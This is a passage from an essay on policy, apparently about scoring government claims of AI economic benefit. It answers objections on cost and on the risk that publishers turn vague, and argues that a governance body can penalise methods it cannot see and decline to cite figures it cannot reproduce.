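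The last, practical objection is that scoring costs money and may encourage publishers to be vague. Most of the rules, such as printing a second number or naming a sponsor, would cost a ministry almost nothing. Surveys and expert panels are more expensive, but 1% of Britain's £200 million for AI adoption would provide £2 million for them.

Vagueness is the more serious problem. The British officials printed their equations, so others could find a mistake in them. The press officers who wrote "up to £140 billion" did not take that risk. If critics punish only the errors they can see, publishers will learn to hide their methods. A governance body can counter this by treating an undisclosed method as worse than a disclosed mistake, and by declining to cite any figure its own staff cannot reproduce.
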